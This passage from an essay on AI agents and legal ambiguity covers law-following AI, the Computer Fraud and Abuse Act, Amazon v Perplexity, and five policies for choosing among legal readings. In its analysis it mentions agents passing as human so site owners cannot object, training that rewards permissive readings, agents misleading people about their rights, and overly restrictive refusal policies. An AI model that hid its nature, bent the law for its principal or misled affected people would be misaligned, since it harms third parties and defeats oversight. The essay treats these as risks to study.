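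O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or organization it works for, but only within the law. They care most about high-stakes settings such as government, and about core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Victims there often cannot rely on suing afterwards, because immunity doctrines protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that rigorously satisfy them. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can already reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability.

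The proposal for law-following AI builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, explains that agency law assumes a human agent has her own duty to obey the law. A clerk who forges a receipt on her employer's orders, for example, has still committed forgery.

When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant authorities, reason about them, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. That is sensible, but a good lawyer asked about the gym would say that Marsh's case has two acceptable readings, and the agent would still have to choose one. They call their article a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

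Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, addresses this situation more directly in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. When precedents support several possible rules equally well, he writes, a judge picks the best one by considering justice, equity, policy or principle. He thinks a language model's training data resemble precedents, and where they allow several plausible answers, developers try to instil values such as fairness to guide the model's choice. Caputo then asks whose values those should be. Voters or elected officials choose most American judges. The judges publish their reasons, and higher courts can often reverse them. A company that picks an agent's values faces none of these checks unless it accepts them or a legislature imposes them.

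### A shop that forbids automated access

Suppose the gym member asks an AI agent to log in to her account at an online shop and buy the cheapest phone. The shop's terms, which she accepted when she opened the account, forbid automated access. The agent has to decide whether logging in would be illegal.

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. A violation can be a crime, and the computer's owner can also sue if the loss is large enough.

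The leading precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, searched a law enforcement database for a licence plate in exchange for money, although his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court ruled for him, six to three. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, it held that a person exceeds authorized access when he may use a computer but obtains information from parts of it that are off-limits to him. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his reason for searching it made no difference. In the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the law professor Orin Kerr calls this a "gates up or down" inquiry, in which a person breaks the Act only by getting past a gate that is down.

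On the strict view, the Court decided only that someone who may use a database does not break the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The shop's terms restrict what may enter the site, whatever the purpose, so *Van Buren* does not settle whether the agent may log in.

On the loose view, only closed gates matter. The customer's password opens her account, so the gate is up. A ban in the terms is not a gate, just as the police department's policy was not. A lawyer taking this view can also cite the Court's objection, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the government's interpretation would cover limits found anywhere, including in "a private agreement".

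Footnote 8 of the opinion is an obstacle for her, because in it the Court declined to decide whether only technological limits count, such as a password, or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. Even on the loose view, a court has authority only on points it chose to decide. The lawyer could answer that the footnote is about contracts that keep someone out of an area completely, whereas the shop lets its customer in and objects only to how she enters. The shop's lawyer would reply, just as accurately, that the terms admit customers and exclude machines.

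*So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, a post on the technology policy blog Project DISCO, suggests that the footnote may distinguish insiders from outsiders. Insiders can agree to contractual limits, while outsiders would probably be liable only for getting past a technological barrier. If so, the customer may face more legal risk than the company that made her agent, because she accepted the shop's terms and the company may not have.

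The table shows how far the two readings differ. It covers only the Act, so the shop might still sue for breach of contract.

| What the customer's agent does | Strict reading of *Van Buren* | Loose reading of *Van Buren* |
|---|---|---|
| Uses her account for a purpose that the terms forbid | Very probably legal | Legal |
| Uses her account although the terms forbid automated access | Open | Legal |
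| Guesses another customer's password and uses that account | Illegal | Illegal |

### What *Amazon v Perplexity* settled

A real case has since decided a related question. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. According to the law firm Jones Day's commentary *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, relying on *Facebook v Power Ventures*. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. But the court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

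On 4 August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel vacated Chesney's injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that view, the user rather than Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* on this ground, so two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same precedent within five months. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

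Lawyers can already read this decision in two ways. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, and the panel understood that those servers never contact Amazon's directly. On a strict reading, the decision does not protect an agent that runs on its developer's servers and opens the shop's pages from there. On a loose reading, every agent is a tool, so the user is always the one accessing the shop's site. The panel encouraged the strict reading by limiting its holding to the record before it.

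Neither reading answers the gym member's question. If she is the one who enters the shop, somebody still has to decide whether the ban on automated access makes her entry unauthorized. In a footnote, the panel said only that Amazon could still use its terms of service to regulate its users' access.

The ruling also complicates the idea of a law-following agent. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the danger as agents doing things that would be illegal if humans did them. The shop's ban doesn't fit this description, because it applies only to machines. If the agent has no legal duties, "obey the law" has to mean something like "do not make your user or developer break it". Developers would then have to say whether the rule covers breaches of contract, which are much more common than crimes and usually much less serious.

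Amazon has since relied more on contracts. The Ninth Circuit left the panel's ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then amended its complaint and also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Muse's users saw a popup saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated terms they had accepted. On 1 December a judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

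### What an agent has in place of a court

An AI agent already has some of the steadying factors that Llewellyn found in appellate courts, and developers could build others.

An AI agent clearly has something like legal training. Models have processed more opinions than any judge could read, and GPT-5 made no errors in Posner and Saran's test on choosing between states' laws. But a model asked to find a way around Marsh's case will probably find one, even if that way would never occur to a judge or would embarrass a lawyer. The model may therefore have learned the accepted techniques without lawyers' reluctance to use them.

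An agent normally has no opposing counsel, since it gets only its principal's side. A developer could have a second model argue for the shop before the agent logs in. The developer should give the agent the arguments in both orders, because order alone changes some models' answers. But this advocate would have no client to tell it what is at stake. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. A model given only Amazon's terms would have no information about either complaint.

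Appellate judges also work from a fixed record, whereas an agent collects facts as it goes and may never open the page that contains the terms. Developers could fix this by having the agent save the terms and its instructions before it acts. Getting anyone to check that record would be harder. Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon could take that accusation to a judge, whether or not it is true, but a shop that never learns how an agent got in cannot do the same.

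Several models are a poor substitute for a bench of colleagues if they all make the same mistakes. If three independent readers each overlook the restrictive reading of *Van Buren* one time in ten, all three will overlook it only once in a thousand disputes. Three copies of a model that overlook it in the same disputes are no better than one. Models from different companies should do better, but probably not as well as independent readers, since the six models in Arbel and Hoffman's study often made the same mistakes.

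An agent can easily write an opinion, but the opinion would have the steadying effect of a judicial one only if it influenced later decisions and people outside the company could read and criticize it. A developer could store the agent's past decisions and show it the relevant ones. This would probably influence later decisions, since Yao and colleagues found that recorded decisions strongly affect models, but their models also reacted to the facts of past cases in ways that are hard to defend. Publishing the decisions would be harder, because they concern people's private business and there may be millions of them.

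An agent most clearly lacks an impartial office, which Llewellyn considered the most important factor. A judge owes the gym and its member the same duties, and neither of them pays her. The gym's agent works for the gym. Legislators could give it duties to other people, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and developers could train it to take those duties seriously, but it would then resemble an honest employee more than a judge. For real impartiality, the gym would have to send doubtful claims to a reviewer it does not control.

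An agent's way of reading cases is easier to learn than a judge's. Lawyers can study only the cases a judge has decided, but a tester can give a model thousands of invented disputes before anyone relies on it. The results remain useful until the developer changes the model.

### Five policies for choosing

A developer has at least five ways to tell an agent what to do when competent lawyers would accept more than one reading. The table applies them to the online shop, where the agent works for the customer, and to the stolen phone, where it works for the gym.

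| Policy | May the agent log in to the shop? | Does the gym pay for the phone? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the orthodox reading that most restricts the principal | No | Yes |
| Predict what the competent court would hold | Depends on the court and perhaps on where the agent runs | Depends on the state's judges |
| Take the reading that best fits and justifies the past cases | Depends on whether customer choice matters more than the owner's control | Depends on who should bear the loss |
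| Follow the principal's choice within the orthodox range | Yes, if the customer wants it | No, if the gym prefers not to pay |
| Stop and ask | The customer or a lawyer decides | The gym or a lawyer decides |

An agent that always takes the most restrictive reading will seldom break the law, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who writes a restriction. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that websites could put many contractual barriers around ordinary activities. He accepts that owners need legal help against real attacks but expects them to claim more than they need. An agent that always chose the most restrictive reading would obey every term that a court might enforce. It would also be stricter than the criminal law, because courts applying the rule of lenity read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

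The policy's defenders can reply that it is meant for serious matters. If a police department's agent is unsure whether the constitution lets it search someone's messages, waiting for a judge usually does less harm than an illegal search. This reply is convincing for the settings that most concern O'Keefe and colleagues, but less so for shopping, and in private disputes being cautious for one side can harm the other. If the member had her own agent with the same policy, it might advise her to drop her claim while the gym's agent was preparing to pay it.

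Llewellyn's advice about predicting courts suits an agent better than a judge, because an agent acts for a client, as a lawyer does. But a prediction is a probability, and the agent needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose it estimates that the customer would have a 60 per cent chance of winning if the shop sued. If it always acts on the likelier result, it treats 51 per cent the same as 99. If it multiplies the chance of losing by the likely damages, it treats damages as the price of breaking the law. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who thinks this way, caring only about what courts will do to him.

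Accurate predictions would also reflect courts' faults. The defendant's character seems to have swayed the judges in the war crimes experiment, so a good forecaster would take it into account. A developer could reduce this problem by having the agent predict the ruling on the legal question without knowing who the parties are. The developer would still have to choose how much risk of illegality is acceptable, and no precedent sets that level.

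Dworkin's method of fit and justification would require more judgment from the agent. *Van Buren*, *Power Ventures* and the Perplexity ruling are all compatible with either answer about the customer's login, so the agent would have to decide which answer better justifies those decisions. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the Perplexity opinion, thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost quotes him. An agent might well agree, but its developer has a commercial interest in that answer and no authority to decide such questions for the public.

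The best answer to this is that every policy involves value judgments. The restrictive policy, for example, implicitly favours website owners. Dworkin's method at least requires the agent to give its reasons, but the shop sees only a login, and giving reasons helps only if the people affected can see and challenge them.

**The principal's choice.** Lawyers may generally help clients act on a reasonable reading of the law, and courts depend on people acting on such readings. If Perplexity had kept to the restrictive reading, the Ninth Circuit would have had no dispute to decide. If her agent tells her about the risk, the customer also has a good claim to choose the reading, because she may be the one the shop sues.

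The problem with this policy is that the gym will choose the narrow reading every time, and its members will bear the loss. Amazon could afford to sue Perplexity, but few people will hire a lawyer over a phone. The policy is therefore much easier to accept when the other side knows what happened and can contest it cheaply. The gym's agent could tell a member that the gym reads the café case as covering only open hooks, and that a court might disagree. If it told her that the law gives her no right to payment, it would be misleading her.

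A policy of stopping to ask when the law is doubtful fails if the agent does not notice the doubt, which is a real danger with a model that gives only one reading. The policy can also produce too many questions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and finds one per cent of them doubtful would ask a hundred times a day, and its principal would soon approve everything without reading it. But those hundred actions may raise only five legal questions. The agent could ask each question once and apply the answer to similar cases, much as a court follows its own precedents.

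Asking a lawyer which reading to use only partly solves the agent's problem, because the lawyer still has to decide whether to be cautious, predict the court, look for the best justification or do what the client wants.

A mixture of the five is probably better than any one of them. The restrictive reading makes sense where a mistake would be a serious crime or do irreversible harm. Letting the principal choose is reasonable where the other side can find out and object. The agent should ask when a new type of dispute fits neither description. The gym's claims are hard to place in this mixture, because members can object but mostly cannot afford to sue. A cheap review by someone independent of the gym would help them more than a better instruction to the agent would.

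### What the law excludes, what it ranks and what it leaves open

A standard can constrain a choice by excluding options, ranking those that remain or limiting the reasons the chooser may use. The law excludes many of an AI agent's options. On any orthodox reading, the agent may not use a stranger's password or ignore a court order to pay the member. One of O'Keefe and colleagues' two detailed examples is cyber extortion, which no accepted technique could make legal. The leeways of precedent therefore do little to weaken their proposal where O'Keefe and colleagues most want it to apply, but do weaken it for everyday commercial decisions, where both available actions are often defensible.

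Some readings also carry more legal weight than others, depending mainly on which court adopted them. A federal trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling on who accesses a website, but one in New York may reject it, so an agent should give the ruling different weight in the two states. The agent also needs current information, because one trained in the spring of 2026 might know about the injunction against Comet but not its reversal.

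Llewellyn's preference for open changes in the law suggests another ranking, with open ways of acting on a reading above concealed ones. An agent that believes it may enter a site can identify itself and let the owner object. If its plan works only when it pretends to be human, the owner cannot contest its reading. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet in this way. However, a shop can immediately block an agent that identifies itself. The ranking also covers only how to act on a reading, so it does not help the agent choose between the broad and narrow versions of Marsh's case.

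Llewellyn's condition about motive limits that remaining choice for judges. Nothing comparable limits an agent unless its developer puts it there, and ordinary training may push the other way. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and *r* for stopping because the law is doubtful. If it takes the permissive reading with probability *p* and otherwise stops, its expected reward is

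*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

A small increase in *p* changes the expected reward by (1 − *r*) times that increase. In every doubtful case, training therefore favours the permissive reading if stopping earns less than finishing (*r* < 1), and favours stopping if it earns more (*r* > 1). When *r* = 1, training favours neither, but the agent still learns nothing about which reading is better, because the reward does not depend on its reasons.

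This is a simplified argument about incentives, not an experimental result, and developers also use other rewards. But ordinary checks for illegality would miss the problem it describes, because each reading would be orthodox.

A developer can test an agent for this bias in a way that nobody can test a judge. She can give the agent the same locker dispute twice, once as the gym's agent and once as the member's, and ask each time what Marsh's case requires. If the agent reads the case narrowly for the gym and broadly for the member, its view of the law depends on its principal's interest. She can then reward it for giving both principals the same account of the law, including the reading each will not like. The agent may still help its principal act on the more favourable reading, as a lawyer would.

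That test would not reveal a bias that is the same for every principal, and such a bias matters more when many people use the same model. Suppose a hundred gyms each face one locker claim and their managers choose independently, with an even chance of either reading. Usually, between forty and sixty gyms would pay. If all hundred use copies of a model that always reads Marsh's case the same way, either every gym pays or none does. This has the advantages of treating members alike and making the result easy to predict. But if none pays, a member who asks around may conclude that the law is settled, although no court has ruled on lockers. She is then less likely to bring the lawsuit that would settle it.

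The number of agents can also change which reading is sensible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers generally did not design existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents, and that an act can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. One customer's agent checking the price of a phone barely affects the shop's website, but a million agents checking it every minute could overload the site. In Llewellyn's terms, these are different types of situation, and they may call for different rules about automated access. Each copy of an agent deals with only one customer, so the developer or a regulator is better placed to choose the reading that all the copies should use.
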